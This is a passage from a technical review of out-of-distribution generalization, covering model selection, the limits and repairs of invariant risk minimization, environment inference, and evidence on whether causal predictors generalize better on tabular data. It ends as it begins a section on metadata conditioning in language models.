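Every method has settings to choose, and the obvious way to choose them favours pooled training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules. The first picks the network with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the one left out. The third uses labelled data from the test environment itself, and they include it only for comparison. The table shows percentage accuracy:

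| Rule for choosing settings | Pooled, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | CORAL, all datasets | Pooled, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from training environments | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Leaving out one training environment | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Labelled data from the test environment | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

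On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage is half a point under the first rule and almost ten points under the third. The first rule selects for accuracy in the training environments, where a network that uses colour is more accurate. If one of IRM's 20 attempts produces a good predictor that doesn't rely on colour, the rule will therefore discard it.

Leaving out an environment for testing doesn't reliably solve this. In the running example, the learner could train on A and test on B, then do the reverse. A predictor that uses both inputs has errors of 0.31 and 0.68 in these tests, while one that uses X1 alone has an error of 1 in each. The procedure therefore chooses the predictor with both inputs, which has an error of 3.56 in C after training on A and B. The procedure can prepare the learner only for differences no larger than those among its training environments. Many benchmarks have few environments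 to leave out. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have four each, and DomainNet has six (*NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization*, 2023).

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. This is a fair demand that most invariant methods do not meet. But the first rule assumes that the new environment resembles the old ones, which is the point in dispute.

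*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy in a new environment from unlabelled data, estimates that could be used to choose between models. The algorithms failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations between groups and labels, though they ranked models reasonably well when such correlations were absent. Their estimates are thus least reliable when the choice between a pooled and an invariant model matters most. Labels from the new environment are more reliable, and few may be needed. A hospital like C that diagnosed a few dozen of its own patients could usually tell an error of 3.56 from an error of 1.

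## How many environments are needed, and can they be inferred?

Invariant methods can rule out a spurious feature only if its relation to the target differs between training environments. Most datasets have few environments, while an image may contain hundreds of spurious features. If the methods need more environments than anyone can collect, there is a strong case for pooling the data instead.

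### More environments than spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study the question with a simple model of the data:

1. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment.
2. Each invariant feature is a fixed multiple of y plus normal noise.
3. Each spurious feature is also a multiple of y plus normal noise, but the multiple and the amount of noise depend on the environment.
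4. The learner sees a transformation of all these features, such as an image, which loses no information.

The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from IRM's objective. If the transformation is linear and mild conditions hold, IRM does not use the spurious features when there are more environments than spurious features. With the same number of environments or fewer, the best solution to IRM's problem uses spurious features.

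For example, suppose there is one invariant feature, y + noise, and two spurious features, S1 and S2, and each noise term has variance 1.

| Environment | S1 | S2 | S1 + S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 2y + noise | y + noise | 3y + noise |
| Second training environment | y + noise | 2y + noise | 3y + noise |
| New environment | −2y + noise | −y + noise | −3y + noise |

Each spurious feature changes between the training environments, but their sum does not, so the sum meets IRM's invariance requirement. A classifier using the sum is right 98% of the time in training, compared with 84% for one using the invariant feature. IRM minimises error among the features that meet its requirement, so it will use the sum, which is right only 2% of the time in the new environment. A third training environment with S1 and S2 both equal to 2y + noise would reveal that the sum is not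 invariant, because the sum would change to 4y + noise there.

In general, a misleading combination of features has to satisfy one equation per environment, and it has one adjustable weight per spurious feature. A solution therefore exists as long as there are at least as many spurious features as environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that roughly d − r + d/r environments are enough to learn r features from d inputs, or 1,090 for ten features and 1,000 inputs. The new threshold is lower, but Rosenfeld and colleagues still expect most image problems to have too few environments to meet it. The threshold also applies only to their model. In the running example, A and B did not rule out a mixture of exposure and the laboratory reading, although the reading is the only spurious input.

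### Invariant in training, pooled elsewhere

If the transformation is nonlinear, even many environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well only near the training data. They draw a ball around the centre of each training environment, in the space of spurious features, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only the invariant features for examples inside a ball, and all the features for examples elsewhere, as the pooled predictor does.

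With 1,000 spurious features and balls whose radius is 22% larger than an example's typical distance from the centre, their bound implies that at most about three in 100 trillion training examples fall outside the balls. IRM's penalty is therefore almost zero, and the difference would not show up in any realistic dataset. But nearly all examples from a distant enough environment fall outside the balls. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time. REx and similar methods fail on the same construction.

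The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that the construction also needs environments that barely overlap, so that the predictor can memorise where each one lies. The predictor can't do this on Colored MNIST, where every combination of digit and colour occurs in every environment. A hospital with a new type of scanner is closer to the theorem's case.

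The same paper gives a more hopeful result for inputs with finitely many possible values. Suppose the environments differ only in some underlying quantity, such as how often colour matches the label, and the probabilities are an analytic function of that quantity. (The values of an analytic function on a small interval determine it everywhere.) Almost any two environments are then enough to find every invariance that the original form of IRM could use. If the function is continuous but not analytic, even infinitely many environments may not be enough, because the function can behave differently outside their range.

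### The two-bit example

IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimization, can choose the wrong predictor even when two environments contain all the necessary information. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this by reducing Colored MNIST to two clues, digit and colour, each of which points to a label of +1 or −1, with half the squared error as the loss. The digit is wrong 10% of the time in all three environments. The colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

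| Predictor | Output if both clues point to +1 | Output if only the digit points to +1 | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Digit only (IRM in its original form) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

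IRMv1 relies on colour even more than pooled training does. Its penalty checks only whether rescaling the outputs would help, and the third predictor passes this check in all three environments even though the meaning of its outputs changes. When it outputs 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in the first training environment, 0.50 in the second and 0.98 in the test environment. The original IRM compares these averages and would reject the predictor. IRMv1 accepts it and ranks it above the digit-only predictor because it has a lower training loss.

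Adding environments doesn't solve this if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in every one. Increasing the penalty weight λ makes it worse, because the solution moves from the first row of the table towards the third.

All three predictors follow the digit when the clues disagree, so each gives the right label 90% of the time in every environment. The failure is in their confidence, which doesn't affect accuracy but matters to a doctor who acts on probabilities. The effect was also milder in real networks. On coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as pooled training, and did clearly worse only when the network processed shape and colour separately.

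Sampling noise also makes exact invariance too strict a requirement. Suppose the digit is wrong 25% of the time in each of three environments. In finite samples, the observed rates might be 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. No useful predictor is then exactly invariant, so a strict penalty leaves only the predictor that always outputs zero. The penalty therefore has to be loose, but there is no established principle for deciding how loose.

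The original form of IRM can also select a poor predictor when several are truly invariant. The paper constructs two such predictors, one with a loss of 0.47 in every environment and another whose loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50 across environments. If the second predictor's loss is near the low end of that range in the training environments, IRM selects it, even though its worst-case loss is higher.

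### Repairs to IRM

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trace some of IRM's failures to labels that the invariant features determine completely. Suppose an animal's shape (0 or 1) always determines its label, and the background (also 0 or 1) matches the shape in 90% of images. A classifier that adds the shape to half the background and predicts 1 when the total exceeds 0.75 makes no mistakes in training. Since no classifier can do better in any of the training environments, IRM does not rule it out, however many such environments there are. But on a new background with the value 2, it labels every animal 1.

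Their fix adds an *information bottleneck*, which selects the accurate predictor whose features carry the least information. In the example, shape alone carries 1 bit, while shape and background together carry 1.47 bits, so the bottleneck removes the background. In practice, they penalise the variance of the network's output. They also prove that, in linear classification, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error if the training data leave a gap between the classes and new environments may contain values of the invariant features from inside that gap.

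They tested the bottleneck with and without IRM's penalty. The table shows percentage accuracy:

| Dataset | Pooled | Pooled + bottleneck | IRM | IRM + bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Colored MNIST, digit determines the label | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO (photographs) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

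IRM's penalty was essential on the original Colored MNIST, where noisy labels make colour informative even to a model that identifies the digit perfectly. Pooled training with the bottleneck, which uses no environment labels, performed best on the two photograph datasets. The combined method is also unreliable. On one artificial problem, its error was zero with three environments but 43% with six.

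Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose MRI, which swaps the roles of output and label in IRM's condition. IRM requires examples with the same output to have the same average label in every environment, while MRI requires examples with the same label to have the same average output. The practical version of MRI requires the average of output times label to be equal across environments. In the two-bit example, the predictor IRMv1 selected fails this condition because its averages in the two training environments are 0.70 and 0.67. The digit-only predictor meets it, with an average of 0.64 in both.

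The table gives their test results on the original Colored MNIST and on a second version, in which colour matches the label in all the images in one training environment and 80% of those in the other. They trained each method with the usual fixed penalty and with the augmented Lagrangian method, which keeps increasing the penalty while the condition is violated.

| Method | Loss, original | Accuracy, original (%) | Loss, second version | Accuracy, second version (%) |
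|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.44 | 10 | 0.73 | 80 |
| IRMv1, fixed penalty | 0.69 | 23 | 0.69 | 52 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69 | 66 | 0.47 | 91 |
| MRI, fixed penalty | 0.66 | 63 | 0.40 | 86 |
| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 0.64 | 65 | 0.29 | 90 |
| Pooled training, colour made uninformative | 0.58 | 74 | 0.24 | 94 |

A model that gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and the fixed penalty often led IRMv1 to this result. MRI had the lower loss throughout, but the two methods were about equally accurate once IRMv1 had the better training procedure. Part of IRMv1's poor reputation may therefore come from how people train it.

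MRI still needs more environments than spurious features, even in linear problems. It also assumes that the proportion of each label is the same in every environment, but the proportions differed greatly between the two training hospitals in the pneumonia study. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, neither MRI nor IRM did significantly better than pooled training.

Wang and colleagues' version of IRM uses total variation, a tool from image restoration, to measure how much the error varies with the classifier. One network learns the features while a second adjusts the penalty to be as severe as possible. When the environments were given, the method raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 74.1% to 75.5% for recognising smiles in CelebA, and from 64.3% to 66.7% for classifying land cover. The CelebA gain is smaller than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues name more diverse training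 environments as one way to improve the method further, so the method doesn't remove the need for diverse environments.

### When the causal variables must be learned

IRM only needs to separate stable features from unstable ones. *Causal representation learning* is meant to recover the causal variables and the graph that connects them from data such as images, where those variables are not directly measured.

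Suppose three independent, normally distributed causes with equal variance determine the pixels of an image. If a learner rotates the three variables, so that each new variable is a mixture of the old ones, the new variables fit the data equally well. An environment in which only the first cause has a larger variance lets the learner identify that cause, but the other two can still be mixed with each other. To separate them, the learner needs another environment that changes the variance of one of them.

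Theorems on this question count interventions per variable. Squires, Seigal and colleagues proved in 2023 that one intervention on each variable is enough if the causal relations and the map from causes to data are both linear. They also showed that if even one variable has no intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues proved in the same year that, without the linearity assumption, two different interventions on each variable are enough if each cuts the variable off from its usual causes. For ten variables, ten interventions would be enough in the linear case and 20 without that assumption, though the learner would still not know the variables' original order or units.

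This doesn't contradict Montagna and Locatello's theorem that two auxiliary environments are enough to identify a graph of any size. They assume that every variable has been measured, so the learner knows what the variables are and only has to find the arrows between them. Each of their environments also shifts the noise in every variable at once, while the interventions counted here change one variable at a time.

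### Inferring environments from the examples

If good environments are scarce, perhaps a learner can create its own. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method called EIIL:

1. Train an ordinary network on the pooled data.
2. Keep this network fixed and divide the examples into two groups that make its IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new network with an invariant method, using the two groups as environments.

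On Colored MNIST, the first network relies mainly on colour. The ideal split separates the images by whether their colour matches the label, so colour is right 100% of the time in one group and 0% in the other, while the digit is right 75% of the time in both. Colour's accuracy differs much less between the original environments, where it is 90% and 80%, so EIIL can do better than IRM with the true environment labels. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) also found that inferred environments could improve on the original ones, and that they allow invariant learning with data from a single environment. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised accuracy for the worst group by 18% compared with pooled training.

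This depends on the first network relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues prove that their split is the most informative when the network uses only that feature. If it uses a mixture of spurious and invariant features, the split may still help, but they can't guarantee it.

### One dataset, two explanations

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that some such assumption is unavoidable. Their example is a pooled version of Colored MNIST with these proportions:

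| Digit | Colour | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63.75% |
| Right | Wrong | 11.25% |
| Wrong | Right | 21.25% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly this table. In the first, the digit is right 75% of the time everywhere, and the colour is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, the colour is right 85% of the time everywhere, and the digit is right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The invariant feature is the digit in the first process and the colour in the second. More pooled data can't distinguish the two processes, but environment labels can, because they show which rate stays constant.

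Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested each method after reversing the spurious clue. The table shows percentage accuracy:

| Method | Environment labels? | Digit is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Pooled training on the invariant feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL discarded colour in both datasets, so it matched IRM on the first and failed on the second. IRM was the only method tested that did well on both without being told which feature was invariant.

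They then prove a general version: for any pooled distribution that includes spurious features, another process gives the same distribution but has different invariant features. This is the most direct evidence in the debate that a learner needs some record of the conditions, or an assumption in its place. EIIL, for example, works when the spurious feature is the easier one to learn. That may be a good assumption, since backgrounds are often easier for a network to learn than shapes, but a learner can't tell from the pooled data whether it holds.

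### What kind of record is enough

The record doesn't have to be a list of environments. The method that Lin and colleagues propose, also called ZIN, uses auxiliary information such as the time or place at which each example arose. One network divides the examples into environments on the basis of this information, choosing the division that makes the invariance penalty as large as possible. Another network learns features that keep the penalty small. The method finds the invariant features if the auxiliary information meets two conditions:

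- **It adds nothing about the target once the invariant features are known.** A hospital's name fails this test if hospitals diagnose the same disease by different criteria.
- **It exposes every spurious feature.** For each one, some division based on the information must change the feature's relation to the target.

Under some further assumptions, both conditions are also necessary. The first condition rules out using the label itself as auxiliary information. If the learner could divide the examples by label, the label would be constant within each group, and even the true causes would seem to have an unstable relation to it. The first condition also rules out EIIL's approach of choosing a group for each example separately. Critics of Peters and colleagues raised a similar concern about dividing pupils by their distance from a college.

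The results support the conditions fairly well. In a simulation where the spurious correlation changed over time, ZIN received only the time of each example. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for pooled training and 16.8% for EIIL.

In a CelebA task designed so that smiling was misleadingly correlated with gender, ZIN was given other descriptors of each face but not gender. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one descriptor, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, which included youth and eyeglasses. IRM reached 75.0% with gender as the environment label, so having the right variable helped more than having more descriptors.

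The way a learner uses the record also matters, as shown by the land-cover task, which has training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy when it inferred environments from each example's location and 62.5% when it inferred them from climate. Climate violates the first condition because it directly helps predict vegetation. When pooled training received climate as an ordinary input, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.6% outside Africa but fell from 58.3% to 54.8% in Africa.

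### Later work on inferred environments

Wang and colleagues compared the same methods in 2025 and found a different ranking. On CelebA, EIIL reached 72.4% in the worst test environment and ZIN 60.3%, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported 50.5% and 67.3%. The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers, but they show that small differences in set-up can change which method looks better. The total-variation version of ZIN reached 69.0%, below the 75.5% the same approach achieved with gender as the environment label. On house prices, by contrast, environments inferred from the year of construction gave a lower worst-case error (0.40) than fixed ten-year periods (0.48), perhaps because the fixed periods were arbitrary.

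For some image datasets, Wang and colleagues used each picture's average colour as the auxiliary information. This can be calculated from the image, so it requires no separate record. But a person had to decide that colour was useful for dividing the images, and that decision adds knowledge that the pooled examples lack.

Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) prove a similar impossibility result for product recommendation systems in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*. Even unlimited data on people's past choices are not enough to determine which of their preferences are stable and which depend on an unrecorded environment. Their method, CILER, resolves this ambiguity by linking the hidden environment to recorded information about each user and restricting how the environment can affect preferences. The order and scale of the environment-dependent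 preferences remain undetermined. In tests on three datasets, CILER ranked first on all 12 measures, by up to 25.6% over the best rival. The guarantee requires the recorded information to vary enough between users and the restrictions to be correct, and it extends to new data only if similar users appeared in training.

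## Does the causal relation stay the same when real conditions change?

The theorem that predicting from causes minimises the worst-case error assumes that the target depends on its causes in the same way in every environment. Social scientists often find that it does not. For example, smaller classes may improve teaching results in Tennessee but do much less in California. Nastl and Hardt (2024) give this example in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* when discussing their results from 16 data tables about people and colleges. On all 16, when tested in a new environment, a model that used every available input predicted at least as well as a model that used only causes, within the margin of error.

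### Sixteen tasks and three sets of inputs

Every task is a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether an adult earns more than $56,000. Models are trained on some environments and tested on a different one. For income, they are tested on New England. For diabetes, they are trained on white respondents and tested on all other racial groups.

| Prediction | Environments differ in | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
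|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | Region | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Income | Region | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Public health coverage | Disability | 19 | 16 | 8 |
| Unemployment | Education | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | Region | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | Weight category | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| College completion rate | Type of college | 118 | 34 | 11 |
| Correct answer in a learning tool | School | 15 | 13 | 9 |
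| Long stay in intensive care | Insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Hospital readmission | Source of admission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Lead in children's blood | Poverty | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Sepsis | Length of stay | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Use of health care | Insurance | 218 | 129 | 20 |
| Poverty | Citizenship | 54 | 43 | 15 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by hand, with help from published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. An input is *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and the target can hardly affect it. The *arguably causal* set adds inputs that the target may also affect, and inputs that plausibly but not certainly affect the target. For diabetes, the causal inputs are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Diet and body weight are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change both. High blood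 pressure is *anti-causal*, meaning it is an effect of the target.

For each set of inputs, they trained 12 to 23 methods, each with 50 settings. The methods included ensembles of decision trees, neural networks for tabular data and, where there were enough training environments, domain generalisation methods such as IRM. They chose among the models by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.

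### Accuracy in familiar and new environments

Models using all inputs had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new environments on all 16 tasks. Models using the arguably causal inputs likewise did at least as well as those using only the causal inputs on all 16. On seven tasks, the models using only the causal inputs did little more than give everyone the more common answer.

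The size of the advantage varied a lot. For diabetes, Nastl and Hardt report about 83% accuracy in the new environment for every set of inputs, and the best and worst sets differed by roughly one percentage point. For income, accuracy in New England ranged from about 60% to 80%.

On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly more with the causal inputs than with the full set when the models moved to a new environment. It fell less only for predicting deaths in hospital, where the models predicted that everyone would survive.

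Five tasks include effects of the target as inputs. Models given only these effects predicted no better than a constant answer in the familiar environments, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. But on all five tasks, models given both causes and effects were more accurate in the new environment than models given only causes.

The methods designed to find invariance did not help either. On the eight tasks that allowed a comparison, IRM, REx and three related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. ICP selected causes on only one of six tasks. Two other discovery algorithms classified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes.

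Nastl and Hardt checked their conclusion by moving single inputs in and out of the causal sets and, on most tasks, by trying 500 random subsets of the inputs. They found one exception, the learning tool, where accuracy at new schools rose when they left out the skill that a question tests. That skill is surely a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly, but the mix of skills differed greatly between the schools.

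### How far the result reaches

The study is strong evidence against simply listing the known causes of a target and discarding everything else. It provides less evidence about whether causal mechanisms are stable.

Some of the sorting is debatable. For the learning tool, Nastl and Hardt count the number of attempts at a question as a cause of getting it right the first time. But pupils who get it right at once have no reason to try again, so the number of attempts is at least partly a result. The causal sets can also be very limited. For deaths in hospital, the set includes only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, with no measure of how ill the patient is.

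A more basic problem is that the environments often differ in a cause of the target that is missing from the inputs. In the hypertension task, models train on people who are not overweight and are then tested on people who are. Nastl and Hardt name obesity as a likely cause of hypertension, but body weight is not among the 18 inputs. Education is likewise missing from the inputs for the unemployment task. The theorem does not cover such cases. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory but suggest that tables like these rarely meet its assumptions.

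### How a missing cause changes the relation

Suppose the risk of a disease depends on exposure to a chemical and on age, in the same way everywhere:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | 5% | 20% |
| Exposed | 10% | 40% |

The records include exposure but not age. Among both exposed and unexposed patients, 20% are older in hospital P and 80% are older in hospital Q. An exposed patient's risk is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% in P and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34% in Q. An unexposed patient's risk is 8% in P and 17% in Q.

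Exposure is a real cause of the disease and no mechanism has changed, yet exposure and disease are related differently in the two hospitals. A model trained on data from P will underestimate the risks in Q by about half.

An input with no causal effect can reduce this error. Suppose that in both hospitals 90% of older patients and 10% of younger ones are retired. A model trained in P on exposure and retirement predicts a risk of 31% for exposed patients who are retired and 11% for those who are not. Since 74% of the patients in Q are retired, its predictions for exposed patients there average 26%, much closer to the true 34% than those of a model that uses exposure alone. But if nobody in Q had retired, it would predict 11% for every exposed patient and do worse than the exposure-only model.

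Several of the non-causal inputs in the 16 tasks may work like retirement. Nastl and Hardt removed inputs one at a time and found that accuracy in the new environment fell when they removed state of residence from the hypertension task or the hospital from the sepsis task. They suggest that the state carries information about people's economic situation, and that hospitals serve populations with different risks.

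The example also shows how accuracy can hide a change in the relation. Every risk in the table is below 50%, so the best yes-or-no answer is "no disease" for everyone in both hospitals. Among exposed patients, that answer is right 84% of the time in P and 66% in Q. A model that also used each patient's age would give the same answers, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no difference between models with and without age. However, Nastl and Hardt repeated their analysis with a measure that gives both answers equal weight and reached the same conclusion.

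### A reply from defenders of causal methods

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined how much each input's relation to the target changed between environments in three of the tasks. The relation changed most for many of the inputs labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task. It hardly changed for many of the non-causal inputs, so it is not surprising that a model did better with them. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some inputs or lacked data on hidden common causes.

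The relation between exposure and disease changes between hospitals P and Q, even though age is unrelated to exposure there and so is not a common cause of both. Another possible explanation is that the other causes of disease differ between environments, which can make even a correctly labelled cause appear unstable when inputs are compared one at a time.

Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial case in which causal inputs do better. In a simple version, the target is x + r + noise in training and x − r + noise in the test, where x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. A model that uses both inputs has a mean squared error of 1 in training and 5 in the test, while a model that uses only x has an error of 2 in both. Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but the target depends on r by construction, so strictly r is a cause whose effect reverses. In Nastl and Hardt's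 own simulations, causal inputs also did best, but only when the shift was strong and affected nothing but the effects of the target.

So the two groups agree that models using only causes predict better than models using all inputs if the other inputs become misleading enough. Nastl and Hardt want defenders of causal methods to produce real datasets in which this happens, but the reply provides only the artificial dataset.

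### What changes in real tables

Fourteen of the 16 tasks come from a 15-task benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They chose each task because a well-tuned tree model was significantly less accurate in the new environment. The drop in accuracy ranged from 1.25 points for income to 34.5 for the learning tool. None of the 19 methods they compared was consistently better than the standard ones. Methods meant to make models robust sometimes reduced the drop, but also lowered accuracy in the familiar environments.

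Models that were more accurate in familiar environments were usually also more accurate in new ones, with a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and methods. Salaudeen and colleagues proved that a benchmark with this pattern is a poor test of whether a model relies on spurious features.

Gardner and colleagues also found that the loss was closely related to the change in how common the positive answer is. Nastl and Hardt's data make this concrete, because they report how much accuracy a constant answer loses in the move. The table compares that with the tree model's loss, in percentage points:

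| Task | Tree model | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Sepsis | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Lead in children's blood | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Death in hospital | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Correct answer in a learning tool | 34.5 | 13.2 |

For diabetes, sepsis and lead, the tree model lost about as much accuracy as a rule that ignores every input. A model can lose accuracy this way without having learned any spurious feature. But for the learning tool, the change in the share of correct answers explains less than half of the loss.

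A disease can become more common because its measured causes do, which is called covariate shift, or because people with the same measured inputs now have a higher risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, separated these two kinds of change in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations. Performance fell significantly in 169 pairs of training and test environments, and in 80% of them the main reason was a change in the relation between the inputs and the target. Accuracy in the training environment predicted accuracy in the new one well only when changes in the inputs dominated.

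Causal mechanisms could still be stable despite this finding. The inputs are only what a survey or register recorded, and a missing cause is enough to change their relation to the outcome, as in hospitals P and Q. But practitioners have only the recorded inputs, and the relation between those inputs and the outcome often changes when conditions do.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a different reason for the success of the full set. If environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best rule for one environment is also the best for the others. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' result if it means that each kind of person's risk stays the same. It is easier to reconcile if only the best yes-or-no answer stays the same, since "no" is still the better guess when a risk rises from 16% to 34%.

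### Invariant set covering machines on the same tables

Godon and colleagues tested their algorithm on six of these tables. The algorithm builds a rule from several conditions and checks each for invariance. In simulations that met its assumptions, the rule used only true causes in at least 96% of runs with up to seven irrelevant inputs. ICP's success rate fell to 9% with six irrelevant inputs and to zero with seven.

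On the real tables, they took Nastl and Hardt's list of causes as the correct answer and the familiar and new data as two environments. The invariant version picked more causes than the ordinary version on four of the six tables, and did better than random picks on four, compared with two for the ordinary version. The table shows the share of wrong predictions:

| Task | Ordinary version | Invariant version |
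|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Correct answer in a learning tool | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| College completion rate | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Use of health care | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Godon and colleagues call the ordinary version slightly more accurate, but on the learning tool the invariant version made over 50% more errors. These errors come from random halves of the data, each containing both environments, so they measure how much accuracy is lost by searching for invariance under familiar conditions. They cannot show whether the search improves accuracy in a new environment. The test supports the claim that comparing environments helps to find causes, but it relies on the same debatable labels.

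### Real shifts where causal or stable inputs helped

The yeast gene deletions are the clearest case. The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoided some of the severe mistakes that pooled regression made there. Deleting a gene is very close to the intervention the theory describes, because it changes one input drastically without changing the target's own mechanism.

The gains from anchor regression in intensive care are another case, although the method only limits how much a model relies on relations that differ between environments, rather than restricting it to causes.

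In one of two more medical cases that Nastl and Hardt cite, Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. The hospital changed its information system in 2008, and models that used the raw entries became significantly worse. Models remained surprisingly accurate if medical experts had defined which measurements captured the same bodily quantity and the inputs grouped them accordingly. Nastl and Hardt count this as support for causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relations. A simpler explanation is that grouping kept the meaning of each input the same after the change, which would help whether or not the inputs were causes.

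The other case is a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, which Cooper and colleagues built with data from 78 American hospitals to find patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate in the data than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would recommend sending them home, where they would not get the treatment that had kept them alive. Choosing causal inputs would not prevent this mistake, since asthma does affect what happens to the patient. The model would have to represent the treatment and predict what happens without it. The case only illustrates how a model could fail, because nobody measured how often such a model would have been right about patients at home.

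### How to tell which situation applies

A practitioner can check several things before choosing between causes alone and all the inputs:

- **Whether the environments differ in a cause that the inputs leave out.** Body weight in the hypertension task is an example. If someone has recorded the missing cause, adding it is the best remedy. If not, the measured causes will probably not have an invariant relation to the target.
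- **Whether people with the same measured causes have the same risk in each training environment.** Anyone with labelled records from P and Q could see that exposed patients have a risk of 16% in one and 34% in the other. Using only exposure would then give up accuracy without gaining stability. Other inputs may stand in for the missing cause, or the model can include a term for the environment.
- **Whether a planned change will affect the other inputs.** A new laboratory, records system or treatment policy can change what an input means without changing the disease. This is the strongest reason to drop or regroup inputs that are not causes, even if they were stable in all the training data.
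- **Whether refitting helps in the new environment.** If a model refitted on local cases with the same inputs does no better than the old one, the relation has probably not changed much. If it does much better, the relation has changed. Testing the old causal model and the old full model on the same cases then shows whether the other inputs are doing harm.

The last check can be done with few cases. Among 100 exposed patients in Q, the model from P predicts about 16 with the disease, give or take four, but the hospital would find about 34.

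## Do language models use information about sources in new cases?

LawZero's case for recording the source of every statement is theoretical. Most experiments so far have used a simpler record, a label for the origin or type of a text. They usually measure how fast a language model learns, or how well a user can steer it by choosing a label. Only a few test robustness by measuring accuracy in cases unlike the training data.

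*Metadata conditioning* means training a language model on documents labeled with information about their source. The trainer puts the label, such as a web address, before each document and trains the model to predict each next word of the document, but not of the label.

A model without a label has to guess the source from the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, express this by splitting its prediction into two factors:

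P(next word | text so far) = sum over sources of P(next word | text so far, source) × P(source | text so far)

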